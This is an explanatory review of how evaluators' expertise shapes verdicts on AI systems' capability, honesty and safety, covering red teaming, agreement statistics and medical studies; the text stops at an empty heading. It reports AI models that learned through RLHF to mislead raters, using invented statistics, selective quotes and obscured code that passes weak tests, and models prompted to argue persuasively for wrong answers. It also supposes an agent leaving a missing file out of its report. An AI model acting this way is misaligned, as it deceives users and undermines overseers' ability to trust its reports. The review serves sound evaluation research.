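# How evaluator expertise changes verdicts about AI capability and safety

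## Who evaluates AI systems and how a verdict is formed

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. Companies evaluate a model before they release it, governments and outside laboratories check it for dangers, and researchers compare it with other models. A program can mark the answers when a question has a known answer. A legal memo, a reply to someone in distress or a plan for a laboratory experiment has no answer key, so someone has to read the output and judge it. Two groups can read the same outputs and report different error rates, or disagree about whether the model is safe, partly because they know different things.

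The evaluator is the person or model that gives the verdict. A lay user is an evaluator with no training in the subject. A crowdworker is paid to rate or compare outputs in small tasks on an online platform such as Prolific, and usually has no subject training either. A domain expert has verified training or professional practice in the subject, like a pharmacist who reads a chatbot's advice on drug interactions. A red teamer tries to make a model fail or behave harmfully to find its weaknesses. The working definition of red teaming in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) is structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, typically in a controlled environment and with the developer's collaboration. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind a chatbot, that scores other models' outputs. Researchers use LLM judges mainly because they can score thousands of answers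 cheaply.

The labels overlap because they describe different things about a person. "Lay user" and "domain expert" refer to knowledge, "crowdworker" to a way of getting paid, and "red teamer" to a job. A virologist who does red teaming through Prolific is a domain expert, a crowdworker and a red teamer at once. Red teaming draws on people with widely varying qualifications. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. Some organisers stated no requirements, some took crowdworkers, and some wanted licensed professionals or security practitioners.

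### Three kinds of verdict

A competence verdict is about how well a model does a task, such as whether its code runs or its diagnosis fits the symptoms. An honesty verdict is about whether the model misleads its reader, by stating falsehoods, inventing sources or leaving out something the reader needed. A dangerous-capability verdict is about whether the model could help someone do serious harm, for instance by breaking into a computer network or making a biological weapon.

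A model's abilities are easy to confuse with its tendencies. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies with the most advanced models, lists them separately as capabilities and propensities. It counts skill at cyberattack as a capability and a habit of "hallucinating", or producing confident falsehoods, as a propensity. Deception appears on both lists, since a model may be able to deceive but rarely do it.

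When a model refuses to explain how to make a poison, evaluators learn that it tends to refuse, but they don't know whether it could explain until someone gets past the refusal. The code therefore calls for companies to match the skill of the people who would misuse the model. A clumsy tester can also underestimate the danger by failing to extract a working protocol that the model could have given, and a reader without laboratory experience can overestimate it by mistaking a fluent but useless protocol for a working one.

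### What "expert" means

The word "expertise" covers four things, and evaluators often have some without the others. Most people use it to mean subject knowledge. It can also mean skill with AI models, which is knowing how to prompt them and where they usually fail. A third meaning is training in evaluation, which is practice in applying a scoring scheme consistently over time. The fourth is having the time and tools to check answers. A cardiologist with forty seconds per answer may well miss an error that a medical student with an afternoon and a library would catch.

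The European Commission code calls for evaluation teams that combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk in question, and for outside evaluators with experience in running evaluations. It has separate requirements for access to the model, information, computing budget and time, and gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. By comparison, the red-teaming exercises in the review by Feffer and colleagues lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks.

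Few people have all four. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, most company employees who do this work have limited proficiency in linguistic, sociocultural, historical, legal or ethical matters. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, considers outside assessors especially helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where developers may lack the data or the expertise. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-speaking models, had one of the more careful recruitment schemes. Its organisers selected people for their education, professional practice and familiarity with LLMs, then trained them on scored examples.

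Other studies use the word "expert" more loosely, and readers have to check the appendix to learn what qualified someone as one. Some studies rely on professional careers. The experts in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) are copy-editors and writers with 15 to 30 years of experience, and those in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) are three certified psychiatrists who also practised using the scoring scheme together for 90 minutes. *LMR-BENCH* (2025), which tests whether AI can reproduce published research, required two academic credentials from a list that included a doctorate, recent first-author papers and experience as a reviewer. Other studies accept students. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) used 28 writers from master of fine arts programmes, *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) used two annotators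 from a university counselling programme, and *DeepSurvey-Bench* (2026) used two doctoral students and one experienced researcher. The "expert annotators" of *MENLO* (2025), which covers writing quality in 47 languages, passed a 30-minute language interview and then received close training, so their expertise is mostly in evaluation practice. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), the experts are three of the paper's own authors.

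The term "lay" is also imprecise. For example, the 131 lay judges in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* were all college-educated and had a 100% approval rate on Prolific.

Self-declared expertise may not predict how well people perform a task. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) had people work out whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. Crowdworkers who had declared expertise in the English language got 68.5% right, compared with 69.0% for those who had not and 80.8% for a group of local students. The paper's explanation is that Prolific's wording never made clear that "English language" expertise meant linguistics. This is plausible, and it would apply to many other studies that recruit experts by having them tick a box.

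### The steps of a verdict

Suppose a model sometimes invents court cases. For that flaw to appear in a published result, someone has to ask a question that leads the model to invent a case, and an evaluator has to notice that the case does not exist and consider it a fault worth marking. The flaw also has to remain visible after someone combines all the evaluators' verdicts into one figure.

Expertise can matter at every step of an evaluation, including the choice of questions. A lawyer testing an AI system will ask for precedents, while a tenant will ask whether the landlord can keep the deposit and may never see a citation. However carefully evaluators read the answers, they will miss problems that only other questions would reveal. Similarly, red teamers told to look for one risk will mostly find that risk. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the range of harms a red-teaming exercise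 covers is decided by its designers rather than discovered through testing.

Most studies record only the final score, so it is hard to tell afterwards whether evaluators noticed a behaviour and how much weight they gave it. Chi and colleagues recorded the two separately. Their evaluators first marked whether a behaviour was present in a chatbot's reply to a distressed person, then rated its strength from 1 to 4. One behaviour was endorsement, meaning agreement with the user's own version of what happened and who was to blame. By majority vote, lay raters caught 18 of the 30 instances (60%) that both clinically trained annotators had marked. Where both annotators saw no endorsement, the lay raters agreed 86% of the time. The lay raters' typical mistake was therefore to miss the behaviour altogether, which a better severity scale would not have fixed. The 60% figure is rough, because thirty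 instances are few and the two annotators themselves agreed only modestly about endorsement.

### Perceived quality and threshold

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, put the middle of this process into a simple model. Their data come from Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes that A is better, B is better, the two tie, or both are bad. The voter perceives the answers as having qualities *q_a* and *q_b*. The threshold, *r*, is the lowest quality that this voter will put up with. The rule is:

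- if max(*q_a*, *q_b*) < *r*, the voter rejects both answers;
- otherwise the voter picks the answer with the higher perceived quality.

The rule leaves out ties, but it was enough for Chen and colleagues, who wanted to explain why Arena voters grew harsher towards models that had not changed. The same two quantities also describe how an expert and a lay user can differ at a single moment.

Suppose a lay user rates answer A a 6 and answer B a 5, accepts anything from 4 upwards, and so votes for A. An expert reads more closely, finds a false claim in A, lowers its rating to 3, and votes for B. A second expert gives the same ratings as the lay user but accepts nothing below 7, and so rejects both. Closer scrutiny changes *q* and can reverse a ranking. It can also raise *q*, as when an expert recognises that an odd-looking answer is correct. A higher standard changes *r*, which under this rule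 can turn a preference into a rejection but cannot reverse the ranking.

An invented example shows how much verdicts can differ when evaluators differ only in how many errors they notice. A model answers 100 questions, and 20 of its answers contain a serious error. Lay users notice a quarter of the errors and experts notice three quarters. Everyone who notices an error rejects the answer, and nobody rejects a sound one. The table gives the error rate each group would report for this model, first from a single evaluator and then from a panel of three who catch errors independently.

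| | Lay users | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Errors noticed, out of 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Reported error rate, one evaluator | 5% | 15% |
| False positive rate | 75% | 25% |
| Reported error rate, majority of three | 3% | 17% |
| Reported error rate, any one of three | 12% | 20% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that an evaluator accepts as correct. The true error rate is 20%, so a single lay user understates it by a factor of four. Majority voting, a common way to clean up noisy judgements, makes the lay panel worse than one lay user, because two people have to notice the same error. Rejecting an answer when any evaluator objects works much better here, but only because the example contains no false alarms. Real evaluators also tend to miss the same difficult errors, so adding people helps less than the independence assumption implies.

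The threshold for what counts as an error adds another ambiguity. Experts who notice 15 errors out of 100 and excuse 5 as harmless report a 10% error rate, the same as someone who notices only 10 and excuses none.

### Agreement between evaluators

Researchers often have no answer key, so they check evaluators against each other. Reliability is how consistently evaluators give the same verdict on the same item, and validity is whether the verdict measures what it is meant to measure. Verdicts can be reliable without being valid. For example, if three lay users overlook the same fifteen errors, they agree perfectly but are wrong about those fifteen answers.

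Correlation is one of several statistics that describe agreement between raters. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. If one rater scores three answers 2, 3 and 4, and another scores them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1 even though the raters disagreed on the score for every answer.

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement in the data with the disagreement that chance would produce:

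α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when their agreement is at chance level, and negative when they disagree more than chance would predict. Researchers commonly treat 0.80 as good and 0.67 as the lowest acceptable value. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) recommends alpha because it can be used with any number of raters, missing ratings and ranked scales. Cohen's kappa, a related statistic, works only when the same two raters score every item.

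Alpha can be low even when raters agree. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters tracked how far models recognised a user's worsening delusions. Four of the models never moved past the first stage. The raters agreed more about those models than about any others, but alpha for them was negative because the scores varied so little that near-perfect agreement would be expected by chance alone.

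The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between the items. Jafari and colleagues found an overall ICC of 0.269 among their psychiatrists, so about 27% of the variation came from differences between the responses and the rest from rater disagreement and measurement error. By the usual convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, 0.40 to 0.59 is fair, 0.60 to 0.74 is good, and 0.75 or more is excellent.

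Two forms of the ICC matter when comparing experts with other people. The consistency form ignores a constant gap between raters, while the absolute-agreement form penalises it. For the two raters above, consistency is 1 and absolute agreement is 0.67. In *Intraclass correlation*, Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019) treat consistency higher than absolute agreement as a sign of systematic bias, such as one rater being stricter. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) found such a gap between LLM judges and human experts. On empathy and helpfulness, consistency ranged from 0.73 to 0.91 and absolute agreement from 0.29 to 0.74, so the judges ranked the answers much as the experts did but gave them different scores.

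### Reliable without being valid

These statistics all measure agreement, but a panel can agree and still be wrong. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) gives the clearest example, using 1,600 summaries that 16 systems wrote of 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had scored every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had one LLM judge score the same summaries and compared its scores with each panel's. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' scores, depending on the quality being scored, and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'.

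On coherence, the reliability of the panel average was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd. The crowdworkers were consistently measuring something, so the data do not support carelessness as the explanation. Their scores varied with the news article but hardly at all with the system that had written the summary, although a benchmark of summarising systems is meant to detect differences between systems. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) adds that the crowd's most frequent score was 4 on all four of the same qualities, while the experts' most frequent score changed from quality to quality.

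Subject knowledge may not explain the whole gap. The experts rated in two rounds and could see each other's first scores in the second, whereas the crowdworkers rated once and alone. Narayanan therefore claims only that one panel cannot substitute for the other. He draws no conclusion about either group's skill and does not claim that the experts are right.

LLM judges can also share a misleading standard. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), judges agreed with each other less after receiving relevant subject knowledge. In the tests with the model DeepSeek-R1, their average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.43. The paper interprets the earlier agreement as based on surface features of the text. The drop alone cannot establish that, since the extra material might have confused the judges, but it does show that the original 0.64 was poor evidence of sound judgement.

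The raters in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) were psychology undergraduates or students who had taken at least two relevant courses. After training in a scoring scheme, they reached good to excellent agreement with one another, measured by intraclass correlation (ICC). The paper warns that this should not be taken as agreement with expert clinical judgement.

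Caban examined 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected agreement statistic. Caban picked the papers by hand to cover known problems, so the proportion across the field may differ.

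## Noticing false and missing information

An evaluator can recognise a false answer only by comparing it with something outside the answer, such as their own knowledge, a textbook, the result of running a program, or a later correction. If a chatbot wrongly tells a patient that two medicines are safe to take together, a pharmacist may remember that they are not, and a careful patient may look them up. A patient who doesn't know and doesn't check has only the text to judge by, and it can be well written even though it is false.

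Verdicts about a model's honesty also depend on what the evaluator checks and knows. An evaluator has to search for a source to find out that the model invented it, and has to know what the answer could have included to notice that something is missing.

People who cannot check an answer tend to judge it by what they can see, such as how fluent, long or confident it is. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of confidence by having 800 crowdworkers each read one AI-written argument about whether the conduct in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. The wording was hesitant, neutral or confident, and most of the arguments contained an error that the researchers had planted. The share of readers who reported an error fell from 50.4% with hesitant wording to 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. Part of that drop may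 be fewer false alarms, because the averages seem to include arguments without any error. Tone barely changed how much readers agreed with the model or trusted it, so a survey about trust would not have revealed the effect.

This agrees with an earlier finding by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), that raters overlooked more factual errors when an answer was assertive.

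### Medical answers

Several medical studies directly compare evaluators with different levels of knowledge, though the models they tested are old. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) used 70 real questions that hospital staff, nearly all physicians, had sent to a drug information service in Hannover, Germany. Three physicians read the service's replies alongside ChatGPT 3.5's and marked whether each reply contained a factual error.

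| Evaluator | Years of experience | Chatbot replies with an error | Physicians' replies with an error | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 1 | 45.7% | 5.7% | 40.0 |
| Advanced | 4 | 32.9% | 7.1% | 25.7 |
| Expert | 23 | 55.7% | 17.1% | 38.6 |

The expert reported the most errors, but the doctor with four years' experience found fewer in the chatbot's replies than the doctor with one. Krichevsky and colleagues take the expert's higher count as a sign that detection followed expertise. However, there was only one evaluator at each of the three levels, and any of them may be unusually strict or lenient. The evaluators also agreed poorly about which replies contained errors, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.486, well under the usual minimum of 0.67.

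It is also unclear whether everything the expert flagged was false. The study had no answer key, and the evaluators' comments show that they sometimes counted missing information as an error. An evaluator who does this and knows more about what a reply could have included will report more errors, even in good replies. This may be why the expert flagged 12 of the physicians' 70 replies and the beginner only 4.

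The comparison between ChatGPT and the physicians depended much less on who was judging. The beginner and the expert found nearly the same difference in error rates, and all three evaluators preferred the physicians' reply in at least 68 of the 70 cases. ChatGPT's worst mistakes included describing tazobactam, which doctors give together with an antibiotic, as a sedative and Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller. One year of practice is probably enough to catch mistakes this gross.

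Some of the agreement may come from how the study was set up. Krichevsky and colleagues had removed phrases that identified the chatbot, but the evaluators still recognised its replies in 69 or 70 of the 70 cases. All three evaluators also co-wrote the paper. They may have searched harder for errors once they knew which reply came from the chatbot. Because all three were doctors, the study cannot show what a lay user would have missed.

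In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) took 263 questions about inflammatory bowel disease from a Chinese book for patients and compared the book's answers, most of which came from specialist doctors, with answers from GPT-3.5. Three specialists and three patients rated both sets without knowing which was which. The specialists found the doctors' answers more accurate, while the patients found ChatGPT's slightly more accurate. Both groups considered ChatGPT's answers more complete, and neither saw a difference in overall quality, so a study that asked only about overall quality would have missed their disagreement about accuracy.

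The patients may have treated a thorough answer as a correct one. Across the six evaluators, accuracy and completeness ratings for ChatGPT's answers had a correlation of 0.76, which Yan and colleagues sum up as "more words, more reason". However, that figure pools doctors with patients, and the correlation was about as high for the doctors' answers. Some answers may simply have been more complete and more accurate than others.

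The statistical evidence for the specialists' side of the disagreement (P = .02) is also much weaker than for the patients' side (P < .001). Yan and colleagues dismissed a P value of .03 elsewhere in the paper because they had run many tests. But even for the patients, a significance test over 263 questions can only show that these three people would probably judge further questions the same way, not that other patients would agree with them.

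A larger study, *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found that patients were not too easily impressed by chatbots. It used 4,257 written consultations between Chinese cancer patients and 17 oncologists, and had GPT-4 answer the same messages. Two oncologists rated the accuracy of every reply, and a third, more senior one helped settle their disagreements. Twenty cancer patients, two per consultation, rated how trustworthy the replies were. In some consultations the patient wanted something explained, such as a test result, and in others the patient wanted a decision about treatment.

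| | Physicians' replies | GPT-4's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations: oncologists rated fully accurate | 95.1% | 92.4% |
| Explanations: patients rated at least moderately trustworthy | 77.5% | 77.6% |
| Treatment decisions: oncologists rated fully accurate | 98.0% | 96.9% |
| Treatment decisions: patients rated at least moderately trustworthy | 93.3% | 50.7% |

On treatment decisions, the patients distrusted about half of GPT-4's replies, while the oncologists found errors in about 3%. At least 46% of its replies were therefore distrusted by the patients even though the oncologists found no errors in them. The patients' distrust also did not rise with the error rate. By the oncologists' count, GPT-4 trailed the physicians by more on explanations than on treatment decisions, but the patients trusted GPT-4 and the physicians equally on explanations.

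The two panels were answering different questions, since a patient can doubt a reply without thinking it false. The physicians also had an advantage because they already knew many of these patients, whereas GPT-4 had only the messages. In one case, a patient with a history of breast cancer complained of persistent back pain. GPT-4 attributed it to muscles or joints, while a physician would have considered whether the cancer had spread. The patients on the panel may have noticed that such advice was generic. If so, they noticed a real problem that the oncologists' accuracy scale recorded only when it led to a medical error.

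Lay evaluators can err in both directions. In one study they accepted too much, at least by the specialists' standard, and in the other they rejected a lot of sound advice.

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) is often cited as proof that people trust bad medical advice from AI. The study included three experiments with 300 online participants in total and used answers from GPT-3, a model that predates ChatGPT. Four physicians first sorted GPT-3's answers into high and low accuracy. When participants did not know where an answer came from, they judged 95% of the high-accuracy answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy answers and 81% of the doctors' answers. Clarity may have helped GPT-3's ratings, since participants found the doctors' answers harder to understand, although the three sets were of similar length.

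The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. An answer counted as "low accuracy" even if one physician called it accurate and the other three said "maybe", so answers in that group weren't necessarily wrong. The physicians who sorted the answers also knew that they came from an AI. Six other physicians rated AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source and found no significant difference in accuracy, while physicians who knew the source rated the AI lower. The experts whose ratings set the standard for accuracy were therefore themselves influenced by knowing the source.

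### Training on what people approve

If people overlook certain errors, a model trained on their ratings may make more of those errors. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the original model is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In the invented example in the previous section, lay users noticed 5 of 20 serious errors. Training on their verdicts would penalise the model for those 5 errors and reward it for the other 15, so it could become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

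Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with known right answers. In QuALITY, a reading test, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In APPS, a set of programming problems, it wrote a program. The evaluators, 35 experienced readers for QuALITY and 10 students with Python experience for APPS, judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

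After training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, depending on the set-up, but the model was barely more accurate. The false positive rate rose by 24.1 points on QuALITY (from 41.0% to 65.1%) and by 18.3 points on APPS (from 29.6% to 47.9%). The rise on QuALITY was almost as large, at 23.5 points, when the reward model was trained on ordinary votes from Chatbot Arena.

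Wen and colleagues also examined how training changed the model's wrong answers. Before training, an argument might start by supporting one answer and end by supporting the other, which readers spotted easily. After training, the arguments consistently supported the wrong answer and used invented statistics or selective quotation as evidence. The model's wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so evaluators stopped following the logic and relied on small tests, which the programs passed. In one example, a program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the benchmark.

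The programming result partly reflects how the researchers set up the reward. They had noticed that people checked programs with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This imitated the evaluators reasonably well, since their verdicts matched the reward almost as closely as they matched each other's. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model misled people far less often, which supports their explanation that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than further training itself.

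The experiment is good evidence that training can teach models to exploit what evaluators miss. But the models were small, with 7 billion parameters, and all the evaluators in each task had similar skills, so it doesn't measure how much today's models do this or whether experts would have been harder to mislead.

### Persuasion by wrong answers

A more recent experiment let people argue with the model. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to discount an adviser that keeps giving bad advice. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. For one group, it argued for the wrong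 answer on the first four, and participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, 61% of this group still switched to the model's answer.

That figure is less damning than it sounds, because some of the 61% were right to change their minds. The model always argued against the participant's original answer, so its fifth piece of advice was correct for about half of the participants. Each participant had also been very unsure about the fifth question, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance.

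A follow-up with 420 participants removed both problems. The fifth question was now one the participant had answered correctly and with great confidence, and the model always argued for the wrong option. Only some participants received feedback after each conversation. The table shows how many switched answers on the fifth question after four wrong arguments.

| Participant's view of the fifth question | Switched, with feedback | Switched, without feedback | Expected by chance |
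|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 61% | 89% | about 40% |
| Confident and correct | 21% | 48% | about 3% |

Without feedback, nearly half of participants gave up a correct answer they had been confident about. They were no more suspicious of a model that had been wrong four times than of one that had been right four times. Among the unsure participants, the figures were 89% and 90%. People did not detect the errors on their own, so they had no reason to become more careful.

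Much of the persuasion came from the argument itself. Among confident participants without feedback, 48% switched after a conversation, but only 16% switched when Jones and colleagues replaced the conversation with a single line stating the wrong answer. Flattery in the model's first message was correlated with greater success at persuading participants, but the researchers did not vary flattery deliberately.

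Prior knowledge helped people separate true arguments from false ones. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the model's record could not affect the comparison. Among people who were 50% confident in their original answer, the model was about equally persuasive when it was right and when it was wrong. Among people who were 90% confident, true arguments succeeded about 17 percentage points more often than false ones. This is some of the best evidence here that knowing the subject protects an evaluator from false arguments. However, the participants were students and members of the public, and their confidence on single questions is only a rough stand-in for expertise.

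The researchers told the models to persuade and explicitly allowed them to lie, so the experiment measures how people respond to misleading arguments, not how often models produce them unprompted.

### Missing information

Omissions are especially hard to notice because they give readers no false statement to question. Park and colleagues planted three types of error in their moral arguments. Readers reported an error in 69.0% of the arguments that contradicted themselves, 66.3% of those with invented details, and only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the arguments that had none, so they probably noticed the missing step in fewer than 39.4% of cases.

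Readers who missed an error trusted the model almost as much as readers did when the argument had no errors, averaging 3.12 and 3.23 respectively on a 7-point scale. Readers who spotted a problem averaged 1.99. When the error was an omission, 27.5% of readers missed it and also either agreed strongly with the model or trusted it highly, about twice the share for the other errors.

Some of these readers may have seen the gap and considered the missing step too obvious to mention. Park and colleagues asked them whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", which does not clearly cover omissions. Six AI models that looked for the same errors also did worst on omissions, and tests with different questions suggest that the wording matters. An AI judge found 31% of the omissions when given a general question. When given a description of the error types, it found 79% without raising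 more false alarms, flagging 20% of sound arguments. When asked specifically about omissions, it found 90% but flagged half of the sound arguments. Park and colleagues did not try the more specific questions on people.

The gap matters because omissions are common. When Park and colleagues examined arguments by the same six models with no planted errors, they found omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of them, more often than any other type of error.

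Subject knowledge should help more with noticing omissions than with noticing most false statements, since a lay user can at least look up a claim that is on the page. The three most serious errors that Krichevsky and colleagues list for the physicians in Hannover were all omissions. One reply did not mention that aspirin and tinzaparin, a blood thinner, increase the risk of bleeding when taken together. Another left out that ramipril, a blood pressure drug, can raise potassium to a dangerous level in someone who also takes potassium. Both replies would look fine to a reader who did not already know about these risks. Similarly, one specialist in the study by Yan and colleagues criticised ChatGPT's answers for not covering well enough how well medicines work and when to monitor them, even though both panels had rated the answers as more complete than the doctors'.

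An omission becomes an honesty problem when the model had the information and did not pass it on. Suppose an AI agent cannot find a file it needs, finishes the task without it, and leaves this out of its report. An expert who reads only the final report may suspect a problem with the results, but the surest way to discover the missing file is to read the record of what the agent did. For such omissions, access to that record may matter more than knowledge of the subject.

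### Expertise, time and tools

Lay evaluators may miss errors mainly because they are in a hurry and have nothing to check against. Wen and colleagues' reading task fits this explanation well. The passages had about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which most adults take about 15 minutes to read, but the evaluators had three minutes. The answer key came from three to five people who had read the same passages without a time limit. Nobody needed special training to find the truth, because it was in the passage, so the three-minute limit may explain much of the 65.1% false positive rate.

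The programming task fits less well. Those evaluators had ten minutes and could run the programs and write their own tests. They spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after training (558 seconds on average, compared with 540 before) and wrote slightly more tests for them, yet made more mistakes. Training had taught the model to pass simple tests like theirs, which made the tests much less useful, though a more skilled programmer might have written harder ones.

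Haste doesn't seem to explain what Park and colleagues found either, since detection rates stayed about the same when they left out the fastest responses. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants could talk to the model for up to five minutes but stopped after 1.2 minutes on average, so a longer limit would not have helped those who saw no reason to use more time.

Access to the truth helps even people who know no more than before. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback reduced the share of participants who followed the consistently wrong model by 27 or 28 percentage points, both among those who were unsure and among those who were confident and correct. Confident participants were much less likely to switch than unsure ones, but a large part of that difference comes from their lower rate of switching by chance.

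The evidence therefore doesn't support a simple ranking of expertise, time and tools. Time matters most when the truth is in a document that the evaluator hasn't finished reading, and tools matter most when the evaluator already suspects a particular claim. Expertise gives evaluators more reasons to suspect a claim. A doctor who has never heard that ramipril and potassium interact won't look it up, even with a good library. None of these studies had experts and lay users evaluate the same answers under both short and long time limits, and both with and without reference material. Such an experiment could separate the effects of expertise, time and tools.

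How much expertise matters also depends on the text. Reiter (2023), in *Are Experts Needed in Human Evaluation?*, recalls a 2009 evaluation of computer-written weather forecasts in which lay and expert ratings did not differ much. He contrasts it with a 2023 counselling study in which therapists and lay people rated short AI-written replies that reflected a client's words back to them. The correlation between lay and expert ratings was 0.74 for replies from GPT-2 and 0.44 for those from the more capable GPT-3. Reiter suggests that the problems in GPT-3's replies were subtler, or that its fluency misled the lay raters.

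Reiter's explanation is plausible, but results from two old models are weak evidence of a trend. The correlation may instead have fallen because most of GPT-3's replies were acceptable. The ratings would then have varied less, which would lower the correlation even if the lay raters were as perceptive as before. The raters were also judging whether a reply was appropriate and made sense in the conversation, which is broader than factual accuracy.

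The counselling study also included replies from real therapists. Both groups rated these lower when they appeared next to GPT-3's replies than next to GPT-2's, and the effect was stronger among lay people. One lay rater accepted a therapist's reply as coherent in the GPT-2 experiment but rejected the same reply in the GPT-3 experiment. The reply contained no new error, so the rater's standard had changed.

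## What different evaluators count as good

The lay rater who accepted a therapist's reply in one experiment rejected it in the next without finding a new mistake in it. Groups of evaluators can likewise notice the same features of an answer and still disagree, because they use different criteria (the qualities they look for) or different thresholds. Such disagreements are harder to settle than disagreements about facts. For example, a reader can't look up whether a sentence is too long the way a pharmacist can look up whether two medicines interact.

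### Imitating famous authors

The most detailed evidence comes from *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, in which 28 trained writers competed with AI models at imitating well-known authors. For each task, a writer received twenty excerpts by an author such as Salman Rushdie, a description of the author's style and a summary of a scene, then wrote a passage of 200 to 450 words. Three writers imitated each of 50 authors, producing 150 passages. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote one passage per author from the same instructions. For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on that author's books.

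Judges compared a human passage with an AI passage about the same scene, without knowing who or what had written them. They chose the better-written passage and, in a separate comparison, the one closer in style to the author's original. Three of the trained writers, who never judged their own work, and five of the 131 lay judges assessed each pair. Each group's verdict was its majority vote.

| Share of pairs won by the AI passage | Trained writers | Lay judges |
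|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, AI only prompted | 17.3% | 56.0% |
| Writing quality, AI fine-tuned | 62.2% | 68.9% |
| Closeness of style, AI only prompted | 28.0% | 47.3% |
| Closeness of style, AI fine-tuned | 81.1% | 80.0% |

According to the paper's abstract, lay judges "consistently preferred AI writing", but they did so only for the fine-tuned passages. When the AI was prompted but not fine-tuned, the lay panel chose its passage for quality in 84 of 150 pairs (56%), which could easily be chance, and slightly preferred the human passages on style. The lay judges agreed with each other little more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.07 to 0.22, compared with 0.41 to 0.67 on quality for the trained writers. Five judges with unrelated tastes would still produce a majority for every pair, so the 56% may not reflect any shared preference.

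Fine-tuning changed the trained writers' verdicts even more than the table suggests, because the prompted results combine three models and the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-4o. With trained writers judging, prompted GPT-4o won 12% of its comparisons, and fine-tuning raised that about fivefold. With lay judges, fine-tuning made no significant difference to GPT-4o's results. The panels also preferred different prompted models, with the trained writers favouring Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the lay judges GPT-4o.

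Judges explained every choice in a few sentences. The lay judges mostly wrote that a passage flowed well, was organised or was easy to follow. They called some passages moving or powerful, but seldom said what made them so. The trained writers gave longer explanations (an average of 126 words, compared with 79 for the lay judges) and wrote mainly about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and particular images. They also marked down passages that explained too much.

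Sometimes a trained writer and a lay judge noticed the same feature but disagreed about whether it was good. One passage had a chatty narrator who used internet slang. The trained writer praised this voice as idiosyncratic and right for the character, while the lay judge found it hard to follow and preferred the other passage's simple language. In another pair, a lay judge agreed that an abstract passage suited its subject and described complex ideas effectively, but found the other easier to follow and better at setting the scene. Closer reading would probably not have changed that verdict, because the judge had already seen what the trained writer admired.

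The researchers suggest that the trained writers judged the AI's work more favourably after fine-tuning because it had fewer clichés, awkward phrases and ornate passages. If so, the writers kept their criteria and the AI began to meet them. But some may have marked work down because they recognised the usual style of AI writing, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The trained writers were also judging work by people from similar writing programmes, whose tastes they may have shared.

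In interviews afterwards, one writer worried about having looked "primarily for just readability", which is close to the lay judges' criterion. Others decided that the value of writing lies in the process and the human experience behind it. A blind comparison cannot measure that because it hides who wrote the passage. The results apply only to short passages and models from 2024.

### Empathy and advice

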